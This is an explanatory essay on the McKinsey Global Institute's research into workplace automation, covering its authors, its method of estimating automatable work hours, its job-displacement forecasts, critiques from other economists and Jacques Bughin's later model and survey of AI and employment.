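# Michael Chui, Susan Lund and other authors of the McKinsey Global Institute's automation research

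## The authors and their first estimates of automation, 2013 to early 2017

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the research arm of the management consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Since it was founded in 1990, it has studied productivity, labour markets, capital markets and the competitiveness of countries. During the 2010s its researchers also began to study the long-term effects of new technology, and their estimates of how much human work machines could do became some of the most quoted numbers in the debate over automation. The usual summary, that machines could do half of all work, refers to hours of work rather than jobs, and to what technology could do in principle, regardless of cost.

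Seven researchers and consultants wrote much of this work, in changing combinations. Michael Chui, the technologist among them, has a doctorate in computer science and cognitive science from Indiana University, according to his McKinsey profile, *Michael Chui*. The profile says that before joining McKinsey he founded a nonprofit internet provider and served as the first chief information officer of the city of Bloomington, Indiana. He advised high-tech, media and telecom companies as a consultant, led MGI's research on data and automation, and is now a senior fellow at QuantumBlack, McKinsey's artificial intelligence (AI) business. Mehdi Miremadi, a consultant in the Chicago office, brought knowledge of industrial automation. Susan Lund, an economist with a Stanford doctorate and for many years an MGI partner in Washington, is known for work on labour markets. Jacques Bughin, also an economist,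 was a senior partner in Brussels and a director of MGI, and wrote about what companies and countries gain by adopting AI, and how fast.

Anu Madgavkar and Kweilin Ellingrud study workers, skills and women's employment. Madgavkar is an MGI partner, and Ellingrud is a senior partner in Minneapolis who later became a director of MGI. Both helped write *The Power of Parity* (2015), which estimated what economies would gain if women took part in paid work on the same terms as men. Jan Mischke, an MGI partner in Zurich, studies productivity, or output per hour of work.

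James Manyika, an eighth author, co-wrote most of the early reports, so the ideas in them can't be credited to Chui or Miremadi alone. He was a director of MGI and an engineer who had trained in robotics at Oxford. Of the other seven, only Chui, Miremadi and Bughin co-wrote the main automation report of January 2017.

### Who pays for the research

MGI says in its reports that McKinsey's partners fund the work and that no business, government or other institution commissions it. Chui said the same in a December 2017 interview, CXOTalk's *AI Research*, where he called MGI an investment by the firm's partners in research "on topics that matter".

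Those partners also sell advice on automation. In the same interview, Chui mentioned colleagues who serve clients on AI, and he drew on their contact with companies to describe how few used it widely. In *A CEO action plan for workplace automation*, Chui, George and Miremadi told senior executives to redesign their organisations and help shape the public debate about the future of work.

So the claim of independence is about who orders the research, not who gains from the answer. A high estimate of what machines can do gives executives a reason to hire consultants. That gives McKinsey a motive to overestimate, but it is not evidence that it did. The data on occupations and wages are public, and some of the findings, such as that machines will need decades to take over half of today's work, give executives little reason to rush. But outsiders cannot easily recompute the judgements of how capable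 machines are, and the headline number depends heavily on those judgements.

### From occupations to hours

The research began with *Disruptive technologies* (May 2013), in which Manyika, Chui, Bughin and other colleagues estimated the economic effect of twelve technologies. These included advanced robotics and the automation of knowledge work, meaning software that does tasks of analysis and judgement. They estimated that by 2025 such software could match the output of 110 to 140 million full-time workers. This gives a sense of scale but is little help in predicting which parts of which jobs will change.

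Two years later the team reversed its approach and started from the work. In *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, Chui, Manyika and Miremadi (2015) argued that "a focus on occupations is misleading", because machines rarely take over a whole occupation, only some of its activities. The job of bank teller, for example, survived the introduction of cash machines, but its tasks changed.

The researchers took about 2,000 work activities, spread over some 800 occupations, from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes what people do in each occupation. A retail salesperson, for example, greets customers, answers questions about products, processes sales and cleans the work area. The researchers then rated each activity against 18 human capabilities, including social ones such as sensing emotion, cognitive ones such as retrieving information or understanding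 natural language, and physical ones such as fine motor skill or navigation. For each capability, they judged whether the activity requires it and, if so, whether below-median, median or top-quartile human performance is needed. They rated activities in unpredictable surroundings more strictly, because a robot that can pick up a box on a conveyor belt may fail in a cluttered cellar.

Next they rated machines on the same scale. They counted a technology as "currently demonstrated" if it had already shown the necessary performance and reliability in a commercial product or a research project. If machines reached the level an activity required, the researchers counted the hours people spend on that activity. The technical automation potential is the share of all working hours counted this way. It does not take cost, law or custom into account.

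To get from potential to adoption, meaning the hours that machines actually take over by a given date, MGI's researchers considered five factors:

- whether the technology can do the activity at all;
- what it costs to develop and install a working system;
- the supply, skills and wages of the people who do the work now;
- benefits beyond saved wages, such as higher quality or fewer errors;
- whether regulators and the public accept the machine.

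In the model, these become a sequence of delays. Engineers must bring each capability to the required level and then combine several capabilities into a product. Employers start to buy once the product costs no more than the labour it replaces, which happens sooner in Germany than in India. After that, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The researchers based the speed of the curve on earlier technologies, which took from about eight years to nearly three decades to spread almost fully.

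Suppose, for example, that a country has 10,000 records clerks, who each work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year at $20 an hour. Together they work 20 million hours and earn $400 million a year.

| Activity | Hours a week | Most demanding capability | Can machines reach the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in data from forms | 12 | Recognising known patterns | Yes |
| Checking entries against records | 8 | Retrieving information | Yes |
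| Answering callers' questions | 10 | Understanding natural language, median level | No |
| Settling disputed cases | 6 | Social and emotional reasoning | No |
| Fetching boxes from a crowded storeroom | 4 | Dexterity in unpredictable surroundings | No |

Machines could do 20 of the 40 hours, so the technical automation potential is 50 percent. That comes to 10 million hours a year, for which employers pay $200 million in wages.

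Suppose that ten years later, suitable software is on sale for $8 per hour of work it replaces, and the employers of 30 percent of the clerks have installed it. Adoption is then 30 percent of 50 percent, or 15 percent of all the clerks' hours, which amounts to 3 million hours and $60 million in wages. Employers pay $24 million for the software, so they save at most $36 million. The 3 million hours equal the yearly work of 1,500 clerks, but that many jobs would not necessarily disappear, because an employer might keep everyone and answer the telephone faster. If clerks earned $6 an hour instead of $20, nobody would buy the software to save on wages, so adoption would be about zero even though the potential would still be 50 percent.

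### What the team found in 2015 and 2016

Chui and colleagues estimated that machines could do 45 percent of the activities that people in the United States are paid to do, which account for about $2 trillion a year in wages. Machines could fully take over fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but they could do 30 percent or more of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations. The authors expected the work in most jobs to change. A mortgage officer, for example, would spend less time on routine paperwork and more on exceptions and advice.

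They also tested whether automation mainly threatens low-paid workers. Across US occupations, higher wages went with a lower potential for automation, but wages accounted for only about 19 percent of the variation. Existing technology could do activities that fill more than 20 percent of a chief executive's time, such as reading status reports and preparing staff assignments, but little of the work of home health aides and landscapers, who earn much less. Only 4 percent of work activities in the US economy require creativity at the median human level, and only 29 percent require a median ability to sense emotion, so the authors suggested, more hopefully, that automation might leave people with more of the work that uses these abilities. This is only a possibility, because the ratings don't show what employers will do with the hours automation frees.

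In their 2015 article, the authors wrote that they had no definitive view of how fast automation was likely to proceed. They expected only that industries that run on software would move faster than those with heavy equipment or strict safety rules.

In July 2016 the same three authors published *Where machines could replace humans—and where they can't (yet)*, which sorted US working time by kind of activity. They estimated that machines could replace people for 78 percent of the time spent on physical work in predictable surroundings, such as packing goods or welding on an assembly line. This was the highest share, followed by 69 percent for processing data and 64 percent for collecting it. The share was 25 percent for physical work in unpredictable surroundings, such as construction or forestry, 20 percent for dealing with customers and other outsiders, 18 percent for applying expertise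 to decisions and planning, and 9 percent for managing other people.

This ordering explains much of the puzzle about wages. A file clerk and a financial analyst both process data, and a gardener and a surgeon both do manual work that differs from case to case. The ordering also separates the potential for automation from its adoption. Machines could do many of a restaurant cook's activities, but employers have little reason to buy them while cooks are plentiful and cheap to employ.

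### *A future that works*

Manyika, Chui, Miremadi, Bughin and three McKinsey colleagues published the full study, *A future that works*, in January 2017. They extended the analysis from the United States to 46 countries, with about 80 percent of the world's workforce. Their central estimate was that existing technology could take over about half of the activities people are paid to do, and that employers pay almost $15 trillion a year for those activities. Like the $200 million in the example of the clerks, this figure is the pay for the hours worked, not a forecast of savings, because it leaves out the cost of the machines. They again found that fewer than 5 percent of occupations could be fully automated.

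The team now estimated when automation would happen. In its midpoint scenario, machines would be doing half of today's work activities by about 2055. This would happen some 20 years sooner in the early scenario and some 20 years later in the late one. The 40-year range covers most of a working life, so someone who left school in 2017 could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from its two ends. The range was so wide because the team varied both the speed of technical progress and the speed of adoption between scenarios.

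They also estimated that automation could raise productivity by 0.8 to 1.4 percent a year over the half-century to 2065. They put the steam engine's contribution at about 0.3 percent a year between 1850 and 1910, and information technology's at about 0.6 percent between 1995 and 2005. They thought the gain was needed because populations are ageing and many countries can no longer count on a growing workforce to raise output. However, the estimate rests on the strong assumption that every worker displaced by a machine returns to work and produces as much as before. If many stay unemployed, or find only less productive jobs, total output grows by less. In January 2017 the authors had not yet modelled where those workers would go; MGI published its first estimates of jobs lost and gained at the end of that year.

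### The public version

Chui became the usual spokesman, and the interviews listed on his McKinsey profile show how the emphasis changed. The business channels first focused on executives. In November 2015, CNBC ran an item called "Automating the c-suite", and Bloomberg ran one that asked whether the age of robot chief executives was coming. The title of a Bloomberg radio interview in February 2016 gave the 45 percent figure and correctly applied it to paid activities.

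By early 2017 the discussion had turned to jobs and the fear of automation. That January he discussed the future of human jobs on the radio programme *Science Friday* and appeared in a CNBC item headed "Robots will take jobs, but not as fast as some fear". A Bloomberg programme in March was about whether Americans should fear automation. In June he spoke about AI in industry at the Aspen Ideas Festival, a yearly public conference in Colorado. In a *Harvard Business Review* article of February 2017, the estimated share of chief executives' time that machines could fill was 25 percent. The 2015 estimate had been "more than 20" percent.

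The fullest record of how Chui explained the number is from slightly later, when he spoke to CXOTalk. He said that machines could in theory take over activities that account for roughly half of paid time, admitted that this sounds scary, and immediately added, "we're not predicting 50% unemployment tomorrow". He then explained the model's factors for delay in everyday words: technology takes time to develop, early versions are expensive, and the cost has to fall below that of human labour, which differs between countries. He also gave the date of 2055, with its margin of 20 years either way. This is a fair account of the research. But "half" is easy to repeat without the rest of the explanation, and headlines that referred to jobs instead of activities invited the misreading that he kept correcting.

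### Why others arrived at 47 percent and 9 percent

Readers in 2017 could choose between three estimates of automation. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, had put about 47 percent of US employment at risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, had put the figure at 9 percent of jobs in 21 mostly rich countries. The similarity between MGI's "half" and Frey and Osborne's figure is largely a coincidence, so it does little to support their estimate.

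Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated the risk of automation for whole occupations. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They used these to fit a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that assigns each new case a probability based on its similarity to the labelled ones. The model compared occupations on nine O\*NET measures of features of work that are hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. It gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and Frey and Osborne counted everyone in an occupation above 70 percent as working in a job at high risk.

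Arntz and colleagues objected that this may overstate the danger, because people in a high-risk occupation often do many tasks that are hard to automate. They used an international survey in which workers report their own tasks. Starting from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, they estimated how risk varies with those tasks, then recalculated it for each worker. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a 92 percent probability of automation, but only about 4 percent of the salespeople in the survey worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Chui, Manyika and Miremadi had found in 2016 that machines could take over 47 percent of a salesperson's activities. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* gives an average of 9 percent, with countries ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

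The three methods can give different results for the records clerks even with the same assumptions about technology. If a model gives the occupation a 90 percent probability of automation, all 10,000 jobs count as at risk under Frey and Osborne's rule. If 1,000 of the clerks do almost nothing but type in data, while the others spend much of the day with callers, the method of Arntz and colleagues might flag only those 1,000, or 10 percent. MGI's method gives 50 percent of the clerks' hours. For whole jobs, MGI's comparable figure is the share of occupations that could be fully automated. That share is below 5 percent, much nearer to Arntz and colleagues' 9 percent than to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

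The low figure also has a weakness. A statistical model that explains only part of the variation in risk produces predictions closer to the middle, so few of them exceed a threshold of 70 percent. The choice of threshold greatly affects the result. A later OECD working paper, also based on workers' tasks, put 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries above 70 percent and another 32 percent between 50 and 70 percent, according to a news summary reposted on the research blog beSpacific. A threshold of 50 percent would have raised the share to 46 percent and made the supposed disagreement between the task-based and occupation-based approaches look much smaller.

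### How much rests on the ratings

All three estimates start from experts' judgements of what machines can do. Frey and Osborne's experts judged 70 occupations, and Arntz and colleagues relied on the same judgements because they used Frey and Osborne's probabilities. MGI's experts judged 18 capabilities. If they misjudged how well machines understand language, the error would affect every activity that needs language, in every occupation and in the same direction. Errors about single activities, such as the hours that clerks spend on data entry, matter less because each hardly changes the national total and they tend to cancel out across 2,000 activities.

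Chui and colleagues calculated that if machines came to understand natural language as well as the median person, the automation potential in the United States would rise from 45 to 58 percent. Changing one of the 18 ratings thus raises the estimate by more than a quarter. In the example of the invented clerks, machines could then also handle the ten hours of callers' questions, which would raise the potential from 50 to 75 percent.

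The ratings may be too generous because a research project could count as a demonstration, though a prototype that works in a laboratory may be years away from a product that a hospital would trust. Activities in a real job are also connected. For example, a clerk who types in a form may notice that the customer has misunderstood it, which a list of separate activities leaves out. But the ratings may also be too strict, because they describe how people do the work, and machines often do it differently. The airport check-in kiosk, one of the authors' opening examples, replaced an agent's conversation with a touch screen, so it did not need the ability to converse.

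The authors prudently treated the rating for language as provisional, and it was the first to need revision. After generative AI, which writes text and produces images, reached the public in late 2022, MGI's researchers had to rate machines again, and they raised their estimate of the technical potential for automation.

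## From work hours to jobs, skills and growth, mid-2017 to 2021

Lund joined Manyika, Chui, Bughin and four other colleagues to study what would happen to people whose work hours machines took over. At the end of November 2017 they published the McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, which compares the work that machines would remove by 2030 with the work that growing demand would add.

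### How the model gets from hours to people

The calculation starts with the team's earlier estimates of activities, as Chui explained in a podcast interview reproduced in Job Market Monitor's *Future of work* (2018). The team ran its adoption model to 2030 for 46 countries. By that date, machines take over almost none of today's working hours in the late scenario, about 15 percent in the midpoint scenario and about 30 percent in the early scenario. The midpoint was 9 percent for India and 23 percent for the United States, where wages are higher.

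The authors then converted hours into full-time workers. In a world workforce of roughly 2.7 billion, 15 percent is about 400 million people and 30 percent about 800 million. They called these workers "displaced", which suggests they would lose their jobs, although the hours come from many jobs that machines would only partly take over.

Next they estimated how many jobs new demand from seven trends would create. Some of these trends would continue without any change of policy. Others depended on a "step-up", in which governments, companies and households choose to spend more.

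| Source of new demand by 2030 | Jobs if trends continue (millions) | Further jobs in a step-up (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes, spent on consumer goods | 250–280 | – |
| Rising incomes, spent on health and education | 50–85 | – |
| Care for ageing populations | 50–85 | – |
| Developing and installing technology | 20–50 | – |
| Infrastructure and buildings | up to 80 | up to 200 |
| Renewable energy and energy efficiency | up to 10 | up to 10 |
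| Paid childcare, cooking and cleaning that families now do unpaid | – | 50–90 |

The high ends add up to 890 million jobs, which is why the authors could write that new demand might more than offset the losses. But 300 million of those jobs come from the step-up, so the total depends partly on building programmes and childcare budgets that nobody had yet approved. Without the step-up, the trends can supply at most 590 million jobs, enough for the 400 million workers displaced at the midpoint but not for the 800 million in the early scenario. New entrants to the world's growing workforce also need jobs.

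Finally, the authors compared losses and gains within each group of occupations. In the earlier invented example, machines took over 15 percent of the hours of 10,000 records clerks, or the work of 1,500 clerks. Suppose that a growing economy needs 500 more clerks, and that the country also has 20,000 care aides, whose jobs machines can do very little of.

| | Records clerks | Care aides |
|---|---|---|
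| Jobs today | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Jobs' worth of hours that machines take over | 1,500 | 400 |
| Jobs that new demand adds | 500 | 4,000 |
| Net change | −1,000 | +3,600 |
| Workers who must change occupation | 1,000 | 0 |

Machines displace 1,900 workers in this country, but only 1,000 need a new occupation. The other 900 can find the same kind of work elsewhere, and the country ends up with 2,600 more jobs than before. If machines spread twice as fast and demand stays the same, they displace 3,800 workers. The number of clerks who must change occupation then more than doubles, from 1,000 to 2,500, because new demand still absorbs only 500 clerks.

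This also helps explain the spread in the published result. The authors estimated that between 75 million and 375 million people, or 3 to 14 percent of the world's workforce, would have to move to a different group of occupations by 2030. The high figure is five times the low one, although it is based on only twice as much displacement. In the late scenario, fewer than 10 million would have to move.

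The authors now simulated different speeds at which displaced workers return to work, whereas in January 2017 they had assumed that every displaced worker would return. If most find new work within about a year, employment stays high and the economy gains. If they take much longer, unemployment rises for a time and wages grow more slowly. Even with full employment, they expected US demand to grow most in high-wage occupations and to shrink in many middle-wage ones, so a displaced clerk might find work and still be worse off.

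### The 800 million

The largest figure was the one that spread. TechYes' *Automation threatens 800 million jobs, but technology could still save us* (2017) opened with a prediction that as many as 800 million jobs "could be lost worldwide to automation" by 2030. The words "as many as" are accurate, but a reader would naturally picture 800 million people out of work, which happens in none of the scenarios. The figure is gross displacement in the early scenario, before any new jobs are added, and most of the workers counted would remain in their own line of work.

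ImpactAlpha equated the range of 400 to 800 million with "roughly 15% job loss worldwide", but that percentage corresponds only to the 400 million. It also attributed the range from almost zero to one-third to differences between countries, but that range mainly reflects how fast machines spread in each scenario.

MGI shares the blame for some of this. Its most prominent range ran from the midpoint scenario to the early one, so the 400 million that looked like a cautious lower bound was the central case. Publishing the full range, from about 10 million to 800 million, would have made a weaker headline but given a fairer idea of how little anyone knew.

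In December 2017 Chui said that predictions of a robot jobs apocalypse were overblown. A month later he gave written testimony to the Little Hoover Commission, a California state oversight agency that was studying AI. The testimony was the report's executive summary, which contained the team's full argument about transitions but not how far Chui himself trusted the numbers.

### The case against the job estimates

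The strongest objection to forecasts of this kind, based on the historical record, had appeared a few months before the report. In *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (May 2017), Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the labour movement, pointed out that if machines were replacing workers unusually fast, output per hour should also be rising unusually fast. But output per hour was rising slowly, as was investment in equipment and software. Mishel and Bivens blamed policy for stagnant wages and thought talk of robots distracted from policy's role.

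Robert Atkinson and John Wu reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *False Alarmism* (May 2017), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which generally favours new technology, they used US census records back to 1850 to measure how quickly occupations grew or shrank. The rate since 2000 was among the lowest they found. A forecast that up to a third of American workers would need a new occupation by 2030 therefore implies a sharp break with recent experience.

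A simpler complaint was that the forecasts disagreed too much to be useful. In January 2018 *MIT Technology Review* collected every estimate it could find of the jobs automation would destroy or create, including MGI's. The totals, which covered different dates and places, ranged from a few million to two billion, and the magazine concluded that nobody knew how many jobs would be lost or gained.

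MGI's authors had a partial answer in their own report. Large shifts between occupations have happened before without lasting mass unemployment, most famously when agriculture fell from about 60 percent of US employment in 1850 to less than 5 percent by 1970. This supports their view that economies can cope, but it does not answer the objection about speed, because the move out of farming took over a century and much of it happened as young people chose other work.

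In a second MGI study, *Solving the productivity puzzle* (February 2018), Jaana Remes, Manyika, Bughin, Mischke and two colleagues examined why productivity growth in the United States and six European countries had fallen from 2.4 percent a year in the early 2000s to 0.5 percent in 2010–14. They attributed the slowdown to the end of an earlier computer boom, weak demand after the financial crisis, and companies still paying for digital technology without yet earning much from it. They thought growth could return to at least 2 percent a year, with more than half of that coming from digital technology.

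If they were right, the statistics of 2017 are of little use for predicting automation in 2030. But an explanation based on delay is hard to disprove while the delay lasts. Their point about demand is also a problem for the jobs report, in which most new jobs come from people spending higher incomes. If automation holds down wages, many of those people will have less to spend.

### Bughin's simulation of growth

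Later in 2018 Bughin tried to put a size on the delayed gains. With Jeongmin Seong, Manyika, Chui and Raoul Joshi, he published *Modeling the impact of AI on the world economy* that September. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, issued a version by Bughin and Seong (2018). The team simulated how companies would take up five kinds of AI: computer vision, language processing, virtual assistants, software that automates office routines, and advanced machine learning. Then it traced the effects on output through seven channels:

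- workers produce more with the help of AI;
- AI replaces labour, which adds about 11 percent to world output by 2030, or $9 trillion;
- companies offer new or better products, which adds about 7 percent, or $6 trillion;
- trade and data flow more easily between countries;
- people spend and reinvest the additional income;
- companies and governments pay for new systems and for moving workers to new jobs;
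- displaced workers consume less, and other harms follow.

The last two channels are costs, so the net result is smaller than the second and third channels together. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), a former IBM executive who summarised the study on his blog, put that result at 16 percent of world output, or around $13 trillion, by 2030. An extra 1.2 percent a year, compounded over twelve or thirteen years, also comes to about 16 percent.

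He found it noteworthy that the accounting and consulting firm PwC had reached a fairly similar figure, up to $15.7 trillion, with different data and methods. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both firms assumed that AI would spread widely and work well in most industries, and the size of the estimates depends mainly on that assumption.

In the simulation, about 70 percent of companies had adopted at least one of the five kinds of AI by 2030, but fewer than half used all five throughout the business. Bughin and Seong described this pace as "relatively rapid", at the high end of what economists had observed with earlier technologies. They also warned that late adopters might find it difficult to benefit at all. The full study estimated that early adopters could roughly double their cash flow by 2030, while companies that never adopted AI could lose about a fifth of theirs.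 This finding suited McKinsey's business of advising companies on technology, though economists had found similar gaps between leading and lagging firms with earlier software.

Chui, Manyika and Miremadi had been more guarded in January 2018. In *What AI can and can't do (yet) for your business*, they told executives that machine learning needed large amounts of hand-labelled data, often could not explain its results, could carry over bias from the data, and rarely transferred what it learned from one task to another. Each of these limits could slow adoption. The last mattered most for the simulation, because a company would have to pay for a new system for almost every use.

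Generative AI later removed much of that obstacle, and by the loosest measure, adoption has been faster than in the simulation. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88 percent of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, whereas the simulation did not reach 70 percent until 2030. But this measure counts a company where one department drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its operations, and nearly two-thirds of organisations had not begun to spread AI across the whole company. Companies remained well behind on absorption, which produces most of the simulated growth.

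The growth that the simulation projected is hard to find. The world economy grew by a little over 3 percent in 2024, more slowly than in 2017. These figures can't refute the simulation, because it compares a world with AI to an imaginary one without it, and because a pandemic, a war in Europe and a rise in interest rates came between those years. US productivity has grown faster since 2023 than in the 2010s, but economists disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI. Bughin's team also expected a slow start, with AI contributing at least three times as much to growth by 2030 as in the first five years.

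They therefore predicted little visible growth by the mid-2020s, so seeing little does not show whether they were right. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably affect by the savings on each. He found that AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of output that additional labour and capital do not explain, by a total of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. That is about half of what Bughin's team expected AI to add to output in an average year. Much of the gap arises because Acemoglu left out new products and new kinds of task, from which Bughin's team expected trillions of dollars.

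### Who would have to move, and to what

Bughin also studied, with Lund, what displaced workers would need to learn. In *Skill shift* (May 2018), they and four colleagues sorted working time in the United States and five western European countries by the skills it uses. They estimated that between 2016 and 2030 the hours people spend using technological skills, from basic digital skills to programming, would rise by 55 percent. Hours that call for social and emotional skills would rise by 24 percent, while those for physical work and basic data handling would fall by about 15 percent. Clerks who moved into the growing jobs would therefore need skills they had seldom learned in their old ones.

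In *The future of women at work* (June 2019), Madgavkar, Ellingrud, Chui and other colleagues studied ten countries and estimated that 40 to 160 million women, or 7 to 24 percent of those in work, might need to change occupation by 2030. The share for men was similar, but the change is harder for women because they do more unpaid care, have less time to retrain, and in poorer countries often have less access to the internet.

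COVID-19 then changed the team's view of where displaced workers could go. Until 2020 its forecasts had assumed that shops, restaurants and hotels would hire people who lost factory or office jobs. In February 2021 Lund, Madgavkar, Manyika, Ellingrud and others projected in *The future of work after COVID-19* that more than 100 million workers in eight countries might need a new occupation by 2030. In the richer countries, the number was up to 25 percent higher than the team had expected before the pandemic. Lund and Madgavkar also discussed the eight countries in a McKinsey webinar, *Transitioning to a postpandemic workforce*.

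Lund explained the change in the McKinsey podcast *The workforce of the future*. People in Europe and the United States used to go from a food-service job to a hotel job and then perhaps to a shop job. "That would now mean moving from one declining occupation to another," she said. They would have to make larger jumps, into health care or technical work, and she thought short courses could help with the first step. A few weeks of training can qualify someone for the lowest level of nursing, though a registered nurse needs much more.

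Automation was only one cause of these losses. Lund said the team had not seen much of it in food service, where jobs were lost because office workers no longer went out to lunch and business travellers stayed at home. The 100 million is therefore not a new estimate of automation's effects, comparable to the 75 to 375 million of 2017. She also said the disruption would affect four times as many women as men. In the report, that ratio applies only to the additional moves due to the pandemic in France, Germany and Spain.

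Her forecast for restaurants has so far held up poorly in the United States. By late 2023, American restaurants and bars employed about as many people as before the pandemic, and their owners had complained of too few applicants for much of the time in between. Lund and her colleagues had based the forecast on habits less than a year old. At the time, two-thirds of the 800 executives they surveyed planned more automation, and nobody knew how many customers would come back.

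## Bughin, Lund and Miremadi after the main automation reports, 2020 to 2026

Bughin had already left McKinsey when Lund made that forecast, and she had left too by the middle of 2022. Miremadi was no longer in the group that led the automation reports. Bughin kept publishing about AI and employment under his own name, so his views are the easiest of the three to track.

### Bughin outside McKinsey

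Bughin spent 28 years at McKinsey, according to *Jacques Bughin*, a profile by the Portulans Institute, a research institute he advises. His CV, Management & Data Science's *Dr Jacques Bughin*, lists his work from 2020. He founded Machaon Advisory, a small consultancy with clients such as the European Union and the United Nations, and became a professor at the Solvay Brussels School, the business school of the Université libre de Bruxelles. He also began advising Fortino Capital and Antler, which invest in young technology companies, and in 2021 he began advising the research arm of Accenture, a competitor of McKinsey. By mid-2023 his author biography listed him as a former professor, though he still published through the school's research centre.

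He no longer had to defend MGI's numbers, but he still made his living advising companies and investors, who have as much reason as McKinsey's clients to welcome evidence that early investment in AI pays off.

### Why a company with AI might hire

Bughin had already made his main argument in May 2018, while he was still a director of MGI. In *Why AI isn't the death of jobs*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he wrote that companies that use AI only for efficiency will probably cut jobs, while those that also use it to innovate are more likely to add them. He had sorted more than 3,000 mostly large companies into five groups and projected their growth to 2030. He projected that the keenest group, the "enthusiastic innovators", would increase their headcount 2.2 percent a year faster than the average company. Over twelve years, that compounds to a workforce about 30 percent larger than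 average growth would give. Even so, he expected AI to reduce total employment by 2030.

Five years later he turned the argument into a formal model. Bughin (2023), in *Does artificial intelligence kill employment growth*, described an industry in which a few companies compete. Each first decides how much to invest in AI and how to divide the money between automation and innovation. Then they compete for customers, and at that stage they can adjust only their staff. Every rival can buy automation, so it lowers costs without giving anyone a lasting lead, whereas a successful innovation may belong to one company alone. If *n* companies start with equal shares of the market, and one of them has a probability *v* of winning an exclusive innovation, its expected share rises from 1/*n* to

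(1 + *v*(*n* − 1)) / *n*.

With five companies, each starts with 20 percent of the market. A 25 percent chance of winning raises the innovator's expected share to 40 percent, so that company may need more workers even if machines take over some of their tasks.

The model also includes profit sharing, in which workers accept a lower basic wage in return for part of the profits. Each additional sale then costs the company less, so it sells more and employs more people. The wider margin also makes an exclusive innovation more valuable, which shifts investment away from automation.

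In the model, employment rises if innovation and higher productivity expand sales enough to outweigh the tasks that workers lose, and otherwise it falls. Bughin summarised the predicted effect on employment as one that "is not negative", which is a stronger claim than the equations support.

### What executives expected

To test the model, Bughin went back to a survey that the market research firm TNS had carried out for McKinsey in March and April 2017. More than 3,000 companies in ten countries, about a quarter of the panel, gave usable answers. About 40 percent of these companies had more than 1,000 employees. Board members or heads of technology reported how far their companies had adopted the five kinds of AI in the 2018 growth simulation, and for what purpose. They also said whether they expected AI to change the number of jobs at their company within three years.

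In all 14 sectors for which Bughin gives figures, more executives expected AI to reduce employment than to increase it. Five of the sectors show the range:

| Sector (percent of answers) | Fewer jobs | Same number, but some areas change | No effect | More jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 25 | 24 | 40 | 11 |
| Telecommunications | 24 | 32 | 25 | 19 |
| High technology | 19 | 32 | 32 | 17 |
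| Financial services | 18 | 32 | 41 | 9 |
| Health | 14 | 28 | 53 | 5 |

Bughin then examined which companies were optimistic, using an ordered probit regression, a statistical model for ranked outcomes (here fewer jobs, no change and more jobs). It estimates how much each company characteristic changes the probability of job growth, after allowing for country, industry and size.

| Characteristic | Shift in the probability of job growth (percentage points) |
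|---|---|
| Starting point for the sample | −15.1 |
| Has adopted all five kinds of AI | +5.2 |
| Uses all five commercially, beyond trials | +6.5 |
| Wants AI to win market share | +4.9 |
| Wants AI to open up new markets | +3.0 (not statistically significant) |
| Wants AI to save labour | −2.5 |

A company that used all five kinds of AI commercially and aimed to gain market share would move from −15.1 to about +1.5. If it aimed to save labour instead, it would end at about −5.9. Whether the sum is positive therefore depends on the company's purpose, as Bughin had argued in 2018. He also looked separately at companies that expected no change in total employment. Among these, AI's effect on the movement of people between kinds of work was twice as large as its effect on employment in the full sample. That fits MGI's original finding that machines would change most jobs and eliminate few.

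All of these answers describe what executives expected. The three years ended in spring 2020, as the pandemic began, and Bughin could not compare the answers with what the companies later did. Confidence about sales may also lead an executive to buy more AI and to plan to hire, without one causing the other. Bughin tried to deal with this by predicting each company's use of AI from two outside influences: how widely companies in other industries had adopted it, and how much the company had already invested in cloud computing and big data. The second is a doubtful choice, because growing companies tend to spend more on computing anyway.

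### From one company to the whole economy

Even if the results are right for each company, they may not hold for the economy. Suppose the innovator in the example above wins 40 percent of the market and the market stays the same size. Its four rivals' combined share falls from 80 percent to 60 percent. If staff numbers are proportional to sales, the innovator doubles its workforce and the others lose a quarter of theirs, so total employment stays the same. It grows only if better or cheaper products lead customers to buy more overall.

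Bughin's own numbers are some evidence of this kind of redistribution. When he allowed the characteristics to influence one another, aiming to win market share added about 8 points to the probability of job growth, while aiming to open new markets added about 2. He called the difference surprising. Redistribution would also explain how he could expect innovators to hire while total employment fell. His advice to managers, that "no AI, more than AI, is the end of job", is sound for a company that fears its rivals, but it is little guide to how many jobs there will be overall.

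He also made a mistake in comparing his results with MGI's. He estimated that a company without AI had a 6 percent probability of job losses over three years. Later he treated this as a loss of 6 percent of existing jobs, or 2 percent a year, and found it in line with earlier studies, including *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, which he had co-written. But if, for example, 6 percent of equally large companies each cut 5 percent of their staff, only 0.3 percent of jobs disappear. Bughin himself acknowledged that the paper couldn't estimate the size of changes. The MGI report's 15 percent was also a share of hours, before any new demand, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

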